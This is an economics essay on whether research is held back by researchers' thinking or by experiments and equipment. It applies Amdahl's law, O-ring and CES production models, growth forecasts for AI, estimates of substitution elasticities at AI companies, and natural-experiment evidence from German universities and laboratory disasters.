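Suppose thinking takes 60 percent of a project's time and experiments take the rest. Making thinking ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Instant thinking would raise that only to 2.5, which is the CES ceiling when ρ is −1. Making only the experiments ten times faster would give a factor of about 1.6. Both steps limit the project at the start, but once thinking is ten times faster, experiments take up 87 percent of the remaining time.

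The law assumes that the work itself stays the same, which is a strong assumption for research. If faster thinkers also planned well enough to need only half as many experiments, the speed-up would be 3.8 instead of 2.2. If their ideas needed experiments that took twice as long, it would be only about 1.2. To estimate how much a laboratory would gain, we therefore need to know both the 60 percent figure and whether better thinking reduces or increases the time spent on experiments.

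### When the quality of steps multiplies

Steps can also go wrong. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts how the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly inspired a model by the economist Michael Kremer. The shuttle exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. In Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, output is proportional to the product of the qualities of all the steps:

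Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Suppose a study has five steps: choosing a hypothesis, designing the test, preparing materials, measuring and analyzing. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time and a sound study needs all five, about 33 percent of studies (0.8⁵) are sound. Perfecting any one step raises this to 41 percent, a gain of a quarter. Raising any step's success rate by 1 percent raises the share of sound studies by 1 percent, however good or bad the other steps are. Each step therefore has an output elasticity of 1, and all five bind at once.

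Conversable Economist summarizes the O-ring theory differently, as the idea that the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part limits the speed of any complicated process. That describes the laboratory with one slow instrument better than it describes Kremer's function, in which a weak step is special only because it has more room to improve. If analysis had a quality of 0.4 and the other steps 0.8, perfecting analysis would multiply output by 2.5, but perfecting any other step would still multiply it by 1.25.

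The benefit of perfecting one step depends on when researchers notice mistakes. If they notice at once and repeat only the failed step, a study takes 6.25 steps on average instead of five, and perfecting one step shortens it by only 4 percent. If they discover mistakes only at the end and have to start over, a study takes about 15 steps on average, and perfecting one step shortens it by 20 percent. The O-ring function is therefore a better guide to clinical trials or large training runs, where errors can stay hidden until the money has been spent, than to work that researchers can check as they go.

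In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) also took into account that people have a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Suppose a researcher spends one day a week on each of the five steps, and the quality of a step rises with the fourth root of the time spent on it. A machine then takes over one step and does it as well as the researcher did, with a quality of 0.8. The researcher now has a day and a quarter for each of the other four steps, and output rises by 25 percent. Using the machine would raise output even if its quality were only 0.65.

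With a perfect machine, output would rise by 56 percent, and an extra hour of the researcher's time would add 25 percent more than before. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even if machines improve smoothly. Estimates that only count how many of a person's tasks a machine could do will therefore overstate how many people it displaces. In a laboratory, they would also leave out the gains from better experimental design that come when software takes over routine analysis.

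### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that when productivity grows quickly in some sectors and slowly in others, the slow sectors become an ever larger part of the economy. Economists call this the cost disease. The Amdahl example shows how it would work in research. Suppose thinking becomes twice as fast every year and experiments don't change:

| Year | Speed of the project | Growth during the year | Share of time spent on experiments |
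|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 40% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 43% | 57% |
| 2 | 1.82 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.11 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 2.39 | 4% | 96% |

Both steps limit the project in the first two years. By the fifth, thinking hardly matters, although it is improving as fast as ever.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, linked the cost disease to automation, in the production of ideas as well as goods. They concluded that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, a CES function combines many tasks with σ below 1. Capital does a fraction β of the tasks and labor does the others. The ratio of capital's share of income to labor's share is

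[β/(1 − β)]^(1 − ρ) × (K/L)^ρ,

where K is capital and L is labor. Because ρ is negative, capital's share falls as capital becomes more plentiful. But it rises as capital takes over more tasks. If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks moves to capital each year, growth can settle at a steady rate. In their simulation capital ends up with about a third of income and labor keeps about two-thirds, even though people do a vanishing fraction of the tasks.

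This offers another way to explain the history that Greenblatt found hard to reconcile with poor substitution. If research compute is the capital, and the ratio of compute to labor rose ten thousandfold between 2012 and 2025, then with ρ = −0.4 the fraction of tasks done by computers would have had to grow from 50 to 93 percent for the two inputs to keep their original shares. AI researchers did hand over some of their work in those years, such as designing the features that an image-recognition system looks for. But computers would have had to take over about 14 percent of the remaining tasks every year, which is very fast. Automation was probably part of the explanation, along with experiments that needed more compute.

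Aghion and colleagues point out that their model still depends on a coincidence, because keeping the shares exactly constant at all times would require automation to slow down at just the right rate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives the rate from within the economy instead of assuming it. In its model, production generates data that make further automation possible, and this shrinks the set of human tasks fast enough to escape the cost disease. Even so, it takes a long time for machines to do nearly everything.

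### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a model of this kind to measure past growth and then to forecast. They divide production into a fixed list of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Within each task, people and machines substitute perfectly, and firms use whichever is cheaper. They call the tasks weak links because total output could not exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if the output of every other task were unlimited.

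Their accounting covers American private business from 1950 to 2023. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, meaning that output grew that much faster than more labor and capital can explain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines did in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33 to 81 percent. They conclude that machines improved at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had kept the 1950 division of work between people and machines while the machines improved as they did, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared.

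This estimate implies that growth came mainly from relieving one bottleneck after another, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The 87 percent figure assumes that σ is 0.3. It would be 57 percent if σ were 0.1 and 134 percent if σ were 0.5. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT gave, the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti assumed a σ of 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March, and a reader of the paper quoted 0.2 in July. Jones and Tonetti argue that the usual estimates of σ for capital and labor are too high for this purpose, because those estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. They also point to computers, whose share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent while computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if σ is below 1, but we can't infer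 from it how far below.

Their formula for unlimited output in some tasks shows how much the choice matters. It is the CES ceiling, with the cost share of the other tasks as the weight:

| Tasks with unlimited output | Output at σ = 0.2 | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times |
| Cognitive labor, a third of GDP | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
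| 95% of GDP | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times |

A fall in the productivity of a few tasks lowers output much more than an equal rise increases it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, picked out two results from the latest version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in November 2026. If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times more productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become ten times less productive, it falls by 68 percent. The formula gives a fall of 68 percent when σ is 0.2 and about 39 percent when σ is 0.3. A small elasticity therefore shows only that a little more of an input would not help much. An input with an elasticity of 0.01 can still stop most of the work if its supply collapses.

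For the future, Jones and Tonetti let new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks and help produce more ideas. Their equation is

growth in ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ,

where R is spending on research, Q is the stock of ideas and q is a constant. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so ideas become harder to find as they accumulate. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy and suffers from the same weak links.

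In the slow scenario, machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business. Growth then reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on its old trend. In the fast scenario, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, and growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 in the March version. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In newer results that Jones (2026) presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are closer to the slow scenario for the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent.

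These forecasts are less useful for the question of labor and experiments than the name "weak links" might suggest. In the model, research draws on the general output of the economy, so there is no separate supply of instruments or research compute. The weak links are the tasks people still do. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. But Davidson's critics think experiments are the weak link once AI does the thinking. Both views can be expressed with the same formula, so the formula can't be used to decide between them.

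### Objections to the slow forecasts

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responded to the January version. One objection is that innovation in the model improves tasks regardless of whether they are bottlenecks, whereas in practice there would be strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. In the example where thinking becomes twice as fast every year, the project is 2.4 times as fast after five years. If the same total improvement were split equally between thinking and experiments, each would become 1.41 times as fast every year, and the project would be 5.7 times as fast after five years. But the project would gain this much only if experiments were as easy to improve as thinking. Some steps are slow because nobody has tried hard to speed them up, while others depend on processes that take time, such as cell growth.

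Coey also doubts that λ and φ would stay the same, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better directions. The model is sensitive to these parameters. Growth eventually explodes if Jones and Tonetti's feedback index exceeds 1. The index is 0.95 in their private-business scenario, and raising φ from −2 to −1.85 would bring it to 1. However, such a change affects the distant future much more than the next few decades. In January, Jones and Tonetti had an index of 1.40, and their rough calculation still put infinite income 178 years away.

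A third suggestion is to add digital workers, a stock of AI labor that grows with investment and can do tasks that people do now. This would relieve the shortage of human labor that holds back growth in the model. In a laboratory, though, digital workers would shift the limit to experiments unless they could build and run the equipment as well as reason and write code.

The blog Bayesian Investor objects to Jones and Tonetti's fixed list of tasks and to their slow pace of automation, which they base on past data. The fixed list probably matters less. Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a new way to do an old task, such as tilling the soil with a tractor instead of an ox. When tasks are complements, adding new essential tasks would create more weak links and could reduce output. A longer list would therefore not speed up the growth they forecast, but a shorter one might, if a discovery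 made some step unnecessary.

The objection about pace is stronger. Bayesian Investor notes that the data series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can learn many kinds of tasks had much effect on the economy. The blog forecasts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links.

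That is true if machines can do every essential task, but until then σ matters a great deal. Suppose machines gained unlimited productivity within ten years in tasks worth 95 percent of GDP, which is much faster than anything Jones and Tonetti consider. With σ = 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold, or about 14 percent a year, before counting any extra investment and ideas. With σ = 0.2, it would rise by about 8 percent a year. A forecast of 30 percent a year therefore depends on machines also taking over nearly all of the last 5 percent, much of which is physical work. Even then, the blog's author expects other limits, such as energy, to replace human labor as the weak links.

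### How long two limits can last

In most of these models labor and experiments can limit research together today, but one of them could dominate later if AI made research labor much more plentiful. Suppose labor has an output elasticity of 0.6 and experiments have 0.4, and the supply of experiments stays fixed:

| σ | Increase in labor that reduces its elasticity to 0.1 | Greatest speed-up from unlimited labor |
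|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 times | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 3 times | 1.5 |
| 0.5 (steps of one project) | 13.5 times | 2.5 |
| 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | 670 times | 9.9 |

If the values that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy also held for research, experiments would be almost the only limit once research labor had doubled or tripled. With the value from manufacturing that Epoch AI used, labor and experiments would both still matter after a hundredfold increase in labor.

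## Statistical estimates of how far equipment and researchers substitute

### A number borrowed from factories

Epoch AI's value for ρ corresponds to a σ of about 0.7, which is what *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) estimated for capital and labor in US manufacturing. The paper found that σ had stayed near that level since 1970. Forecasters applied this figure to AI research mainly because nobody had an estimate for AI research itself. Such an estimate requires the prices and quantities of both inputs over many years. The US government collects this data from factories in a regular census, which Oberfield and Raval used for the years 1987 to 2007, but AI companies rarely publish theirs.

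The estimate is fairly uncertain even for factories. In the final version of their paper, published in 2021, Oberfield and Raval gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and reported a slight decline since 1970. With equal weights, the ceiling is about 5 at a σ of 0.7 but only 2 at 0.5.

The value of σ also depends on whether it is measured for one plant or a whole industry. When wages rise, each plant replaces some workers with machines, and production also shifts to plants that use less labor. The figure of 0.7 includes both effects. In *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, Raval (2018) used differences in local wages to estimate σ for individual plants and found values between 0.3 and 0.5. A single AI company that cannot pass work to a differently organized rival may be more like a plant than an industry. With equal weights, its ceiling would then be between 1.3 and 2.

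The analogy with research is weaker still. A factory machine repeats an operation already designed, whereas an experiment produces information. A researcher who thinks carefully may not need the experiment, which would make σ higher than in a factory. But an untested idea may be worth very little, which would make σ lower. Data on factories can't show which effect is larger.

### American research since the 1960s

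*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimated σ for American research as a whole between 1968 and 2019. In an influential paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had argued that the number of researchers has risen dramatically while productivity growth has not, so ideas are getting harder to find. Growiec and colleagues objected that this calculation counts only people. If researchers also need equipment, a shortage of it can reduce output per researcher even when ideas are as easy to find as ever.

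They measured output by patent applications, which grew 3.2 percent a year. For labor, they counted the scientists, engineers, technicians and similar workers in a government survey, whose number grew 2.1 percent a year. To measure research capital, they added each year's R&D investment to what remained from earlier years after 15 percent annual depreciation. This stock grew 3.4 percent a year. They took the price of labor from wages and the price of capital from the real interest rate plus depreciation.

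Their production function is a CES function in which each input has its own productivity:

Y = [η(A_K K)^ρ + (1 − η)(A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is research capital, η is its weight, and A_K and A_L are the productivities of a unit of capital and a unit of labor. Growiec and colleagues estimated this together with a second equation, which follows from the equal-returns rule for budgets:

ln(rK / wL) = constant + ρ ln(A_K K / A_L L).

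Nobody can observe A_K and A_L, so Growiec and colleagues had to assume what sort of path each one followed. Their estimate of σ depends heavily on that assumption:

| Productivity of labor | Productivity of capital | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | No change | 0.84 |
| Growth that may speed up or slow down | No change | 2.53 |
| Steady growth | Steady growth | 0.74 |
| Growth that may speed up or slow down | Growth that may speed up or slow down | 0.99 |
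| Steady growth | A trend with a long wave around it | 0.79 |
| The same, with η estimated instead of set at 1/3 | A trend with a long wave around it | 0.76 |

Growiec and colleagues prefer the last two versions and base their headline range of 0.7 to 0.8 on them. These versions fit the data much better than the others and are the only ones that reject a σ of 1 at the 5 percent level. Versions with a wave give a σ of about 0.6 when output is measured by productivity growth, and 0.75 to 0.84 when it is measured by highly cited patents. So complements are the better reading of these data, but only if the productivity of research capital really did fall, rise and level off as the wave requires. Growiec and colleagues note that the rise coincided with the spread of computers from the 1980s to the 2000s, which makes the pattern plausible.

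It is less clear what their capital series measures. Their examples of research capital include computing facilities, a large telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. But the official investment series treats research itself as the asset and values it largely by what it cost to carry out, including salaries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites National Science Foundation data that put labor at around 70 percent of R&D spending. Much of the measured capital is therefore the accumulated work of earlier researchers, and the estimate may reflect how scientists build on past research more than how they use instruments.

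Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a US Census Bureau working paper, also finds that the estimates favor complements. It credits inputs other than labor with at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s. The standard way to divide up the credit is

growth in ideas = (s_L × growth in labor) + (s_N × growth in other inputs) + growth in productivity,

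where s_L and s_N are output elasticities, which economists usually measure by shares of spending.

Suppose that labor takes 70 percent of spending and grows by 2 percent a year, while other inputs take 30 percent and grow by 8 percent. Labor then contributes 1.4 percentage points of growth and the other inputs contribute 2.4, or 63 percent of the total. To reach 77 percent with these shares, the other inputs would have to grow nearly eight times as fast as labor. If the shares were equal, 3.3 times as fast would be enough. The result also depends on price indexes. If the price of computers halves and a laboratory spends the same amount on them, its input of computers doubles.

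An input can account for most of past growth without being the bottleneck. In the example, one percent more labor still raises output by 0.7 percent, more than twice as much as one percent more of the other inputs. The other inputs account for most of the growth because they grew much faster than labor. Ekerdt shows that a similar pattern would appear even in a model economy on a balanced growth path, so an increase in the share of the country's resources devoted to research does not by itself explain the result.

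Ekerdt also shows that output growth slows over time if the other inputs are complements to labor and grow faster than labor does. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, if labor grows by 2 percent a year and the other inputs by 8 percent, output grows by 5 percent a year at first but by only 3.4 percent after fifty years. Ideas would seem to be getting harder to find, even though the production function had not changed.

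### Four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gives the first estimates of σ for leading AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company picks the cheapest combination of staff and research compute for the research it wants to do, and they infer σ from how that combination changes with prices. They don't use any measure of research output.

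Let K now stand for research compute, r for its price and w for the wage. In a CES function, the ratio of the two marginal products is

MP_K / MP_L = [α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^(−1/σ).

A company that minimizes its costs makes this ratio equal to r/w. Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln[α/(1 − α)] + σ ln(w/r).

The slope of a regression of ln(K/L) on ln(w/r) is therefore an estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

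They then tried counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, as Davidson had proposed. If the largest training run uses T units of compute and an experiment needs 1/x of that, a company can run E = xK/T experiments at a cost of rT/x each. Applying the same rule to E and L, and then converting experiments back into compute, gives

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T.

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that companies need staff and experiments in fixed proportions. With equal weights on the two inputs, a hundred times as much labor would speed up research about 35-fold under the raw-compute estimate, and not at all if σ is zero.

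Both results draw on the same trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but companies bought so much more of it that their spending on compute rose relative to their spending on staff. Frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment went up even though each operation became cheaper. Suppose, for example, that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, research compute and the largest training run both grow a thousandfold, and the number of employees grows tenfold:

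| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls to 1/10 | Rises 100 times |
| Quantity per employee | Rises 100 times | Falls to 1/10 |
| Spending relative to wages | Rises 10 times | Rises 10 times |
| σ implied by these changes | 2 | 0.5 |

A rising share of spending on an input suggests that it substitutes easily for other inputs if its price is falling, but that it complements them if its price is rising. The rising share can therefore be evidence for either substitutes or complements, depending on whether the input is measured in compute or in experiments.

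The trends in this example give 0.5 for experiments, not zero. To see why the regression gives a lower number, we need to look at how Whitfill and Wu measured research compute. They had no yearly figures, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. T is just 3K, and the equation above becomes one for staff numbers alone:

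ln L = constant + σ ln(rT/w).

According to this equation, a company with substitutable inputs should employ more people as experiments become more expensive. Whitfill and Wu took σ from the coefficient on relative prices in a regression that fitted training compute separately. They found that when training compute was similar, headcount varied little with the relative price of labor and compute. This is rather weak evidence for fixed proportions, especially since the headcounts include people who don't do research.

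Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate for experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot. In the example, if research compute still grew a thousandfold but the largest training run grew only a hundredfold, the trends would imply a σ of 0 instead of 0.5. If the largest run grew ten thousandfold, they would imply 0.67. The level of the ratio may also be wrong. It implies that experiments took 25 percent of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, while Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 90 percent. An error in the level would not affect σ if it were the same every year, but there is little reason to expect that.

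Whitfill and Wu checked their results in several ways:

| Version | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for near-frontier experiments, but the other estimate fell from well above 1 to slightly below it when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. A σ of 0.89 nominally makes the two inputs complements. But with equal weights its ceiling is above 300, so the shortage of compute would hardly matter for a long time.

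The estimate of −0.10 is also imprecise. Whitfill and Wu put its standard error at 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data, so an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval would extend up to about 0.7, the value from manufacturing.

They give one argument for preferring the version with experiments. Adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate of σ enormously, which they say should not happen if raw compute is the right input. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so adding it puts nearly the same variable on both sides of the equation. The estimate could easily change even if raw compute were the right input.

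Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings "inconclusive" and say it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labor. Their finding supports that possibility but gives little reason to think σ is close to zero.

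### Why better data might not be enough

Some of the trouble comes from missing figures, and companies could fix that by publishing them. But even perfect records of prices and quantities would leave σ uncertain if the productivity of the inputs was changing. With separate productivities for compute and labor, a cost-minimizing company chooses

K/L = constant × (w/r)^σ × (A_K/A_L)^(σ − 1).

In the earlier example, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and compute per employee rises a hundredfold. If productivity hasn't changed, σ is 2. But a σ of 0.5 fits equally well if a unit of compute has become a thousand times less productive relative to labor. In that case, the fall in price multiplies compute per employee by 3.2, and the loss of productivity multiplies it by another 32, because the company needs more compute to get the same use.

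The version with near-frontier experiments is based on this assumption. When the largest training run grows a thousandfold, each unit of compute covers a thousandth as much of an experiment. Better algorithms would have the opposite effect. If they made each unit of compute ten times as useful for experiments, the same data would imply a σ of 1.5. Without further assumptions, economists can't separate substitution from changes in the productivity of particular inputs, a problem Growiec and colleagues call the Diamond–McFadden impossibility theorem. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because they are based on different assumptions about productivity, and Growiec and colleagues' estimates range from 0.74 to 2.53 for the same reason.

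Another difficulty is that companies choose their inputs in response to things that economists can't see. *Production Functions and Productivity* traces this problem to work by Marschak and Andrews in 1944. Suppose a breakthrough makes a field more productive, and laboratories respond by hiring. A regression of output on inputs will attribute some of the gains from the breakthrough to the new staff. Such regressions usually overstate the effect of inputs that firms can adjust quickly, such as labor, and understate the effect of those they adjust slowly, such as buildings.

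Regressions on prices have a similar weakness. If researchers become more skilled at using compute, companies may pay them more and also give them more compute. Compute per employee would then rise along with wages even if neither input could replace the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this by using only the part of the change in relative prices that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for experiments. This method helps with distortions that arise inside an AI company, but less with slow trends, because local wages, AI salaries and compute use can all rise over the same decade for different reasons.

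Studies that need a measure of output face another problem, because patents are a poor count of ideas. Some are worth a great deal but most are not, and companies' readiness to apply for them changes over time. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that tracked patenting by all US firms for 45 years. The study found that patents per unit of R&D input rose on average, while firm growth declined after accounting for growth in patents. Measuring ideas by patents therefore tends to give a more optimistic picture than measuring them by productivity.

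The choice of how to measure research output reverses a major result in Growiec and colleagues' estimates. Each year, labor becomes 1.1 percent more productive in research when output is measured by patents, but 2.5 percent less productive when it is measured by productivity growth. The choice affects σ less, in part because patents don't appear in the spending equation.

Even a good estimate describes only the range of inputs in the data. In Growiec and colleagues' series, capital per researcher roughly doubled in 51 years. Compute per employee at AI companies changed much more, but no company in the data had a hundred times as much labor with the same compute. Suppose that extra labor spent on planning can easily reduce the number of experiments a project needs from 100 to 10, but no further. Someone with data only from projects with more than 20 experiments would see easy substitution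 and no sign of the limit.

Whitfill and Wu also treat all labor as the same, so their estimates apply to hiring more employees like the current ones. Greenblatt's aliens and Davidson's superintelligent researchers differ from current staff in speed and ability, which might change how many experiments they need.

### How substitutable, and which is scarce

The two studies of American research agree that labor and other inputs are complements, but they disagree about which is scarce. In Ekerdt's account, the other inputs grew much faster than the workforce, so slow growth in labor increasingly holds back research. Growiec and colleagues conclude that research capital is the scarce input, and they recommend building up more of it and "not necessarily" hiring more staff.

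Growiec and colleagues find that measured capital grew faster than labor, at 3.4 percent a year against 2.1 percent. They still conclude that capital is in short supply, because they adjust both inputs for productivity. They estimate that the productivity of labor rose by 1.1 percent a year, while that of capital trended down by 1.3 to 1.6 percent a year, with a large wave around the trend. On these trends alone, effective labor grew by about 3.2 percent a year and effective capital by about 2 percent. Because the shortage of capital is inferred from productivities that nobody can observe, it is much less secure than the finding that the inputs are complements.

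Capital can also lag behind labor without being the more important limit. In Growiec and colleagues' function, capital's output elasticity at the period's average conditions is η, which they either set at 1/3 or estimated at 0.42. Labor's elasticity is then 0.67 or 0.58, so one percent more labor adds more ideas than one percent more capital. Their second equation also assumes that the last dollar spent on capital yields the same return as the last dollar spent on labor. If that is true, a funder with a little extra money has no reason to prefer equipment to people, however scarce equipment has become.

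These elasticities matter more than the label "scarce" for judging whether both inputs bind. With η at 1/3 and σ at 0.79, a threefold rise or fall in the ratio of effective capital to labor moves capital's elasticity only between 0.27 and 0.40, so both inputs would limit research throughout that range. This follows fairly robustly from Growiec and colleagues' estimates, as long as the weight η is roughly right. The weight matters a good deal for large changes, though. Their two preferred versions have almost the same σ, but unlimited labor could speed up research by a factor of at most about 67 with η at 1/3 and about 16 with η at 0.42.

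Whitfill and Wu's regressions contain even less information about present scarcity. The slope gives σ, but the weight α is part of the constant, which they let vary by company to allow for lasting differences, so α can't be separated from those differences. Spending shares can help supply the missing information if companies choose them well.

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero, Whitfill and Wu's assumption that companies minimize costs implies that equipment and researchers normally limit AI research at the same time. Because they assume this balance, their method cannot test it. A test requires a change in one input that the company did not choose.

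## Natural experiments: sudden losses and gains of people or equipment

Wars, fires and political purges sometimes deprive laboratories of scientists or equipment. When such an event hits some laboratories and spares similar ones, economists treat it as a natural experiment, because the spared laboratories show roughly what would have happened to the others without the loss. A trend offers no such comparison, because laboratories usually add people and equipment together, and add more of both when their field is doing well.

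Suppose a laboratory uses labor and experiments in fixed proportions, with one unit of labor per experiment, and has 100 units of labor but capacity for 150 experiments. If a fire destroys 10 percent of the capacity, the laboratory can still run 135 experiments, more than it has labor for, so its output stays the same. If 10 percent of the staff leave, output falls by 10 percent. So if a small loss of either input would lower output, both inputs were limiting. This test works only for small losses. A fire that destroyed half the capacity would leave room for only 75 experiments and cut output by 25 percent, even though capacity was not limiting before the fire.

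### Dismissals and bombing at German universities

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, studied losses of scientists and facilities in the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments of German and Austrian universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed part of the universities' facilities. Both losses were much larger in some departments than in others.

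A loss of 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output was still lower decades later. A 10 percent loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. Losing scientists therefore did roughly four times as much damage as losing the same share of physical capital. These effects are measured in standard deviations rather than percentages, so they do not give output elasticities directly. If doubling both inputs doubles output, however, the ratio implies elasticities of about 0.8 for labor and 0.2 for physical capital.

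That ratio is very uneven, but far less so than it would be if only one input limited research. It roughly matches what the equal-returns rule predicts for a department that spends four times as much on people as on facilities. The ratio is only approximate, since the two shocks came about ten years apart and damage to buildings is a crude measure of lost experiments. Science in the 1930s also depended much less on expensive equipment than it does now.

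How long the losses lasted is a different question from how much each input limited research. Waldinger found that dismissing star scientists caused much larger reductions because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists. A department that lost a star therefore hired less well afterward, and the long-run effect includes the results of that weaker hiring. Universities could also rebuild a bombed laboratory more easily than they could replace a leading physicist.

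### Fires and floods in individual laboratories

Department averages can hide what happens to the scientists who lose their equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, followed individual laboratory heads after fires, floods, technical failures and attacks by animal-rights and environmental extremists. They searched news archives and incident reports, wrote to about 16,000 scientists for missing details, and ended up with 102 events between 1980 and 2012. They excluded events that killed or injured scientists or that scientists seemed to have caused by carelessness.

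These events damaged the laboratories of 244 heads in the sample. Baruffaldi and Gaessler matched each one with a scientist elsewhere who had a similar field, career stage and publication record, and compared the two scientists in each pair for up to 20 years before and after the event. The two groups published at nearly the same rate beforehand. Afterward, the affected heads published 16 percent fewer papers, or 18 percent fewer when papers in high-impact journals are given more weight. The gap was about 0.6 papers a year and had not closed after 15 years.

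The effect varied a good deal with the size and type of loss. The percentages below use the weighted count:

| Loss | Change in output |
|---|---|
| None (other laboratories in the same department) | +8%, not statistically significant |
| Damage under $100,000 | −8%, not statistically significant |
| $100,000 to $1 million | −20% |
| $1 million to $10 million | −26% |
| $10 million or more | −21% |
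| Only generic equipment, which vendors sell | −6%, not statistically significant |
| At least some specialized equipment or material, which scientists had made themselves | −24% |
| Only off-the-shelf equipment, in the oldest third of laboratories | +63% |

Loss of equipment explains the decline better than stress or loss of staff does. In most sciences, the last author of a paper is the head of the laboratory that supplied the equipment, and the first author did most of the work. The affected heads published about 18 percent fewer papers as last author, but their first-author papers did not decline. The number of coauthors per paper hardly changed. Affected heads were more likely to stop publishing or to move to a lower-ranked institution, but the decline remained when Baruffaldi and Gaessler excluded those who did.

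A 16 percent decline is hard to convert into an elasticity because nobody knows what share of its useful equipment each laboratory lost. The elasticity would be about 0.25 if the share was half, and about 0.08 if it was 90 percent. Repair bills don't measure that share. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did an estimated $4 million of damage, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

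Such strains are also partly research labor in another form. In the model that Baruffaldi and Gaessler use to interpret their results, a scientist spends a share i of their time building specialized equipment, K, and the rest producing results:

output = (1 − i) × A × K^β,

where A is the productivity of the research topic and β measures how much specialized equipment matters. A fire destroys the product of past labor, and rebuilding takes up present labor. Money helps only so far because no vendor sells the missing strain. The model assumes that time and equipment both limit output, so the model itself is not evidence that they do. But it does explain why the line between the two inputs is blurry in a working laboratory.

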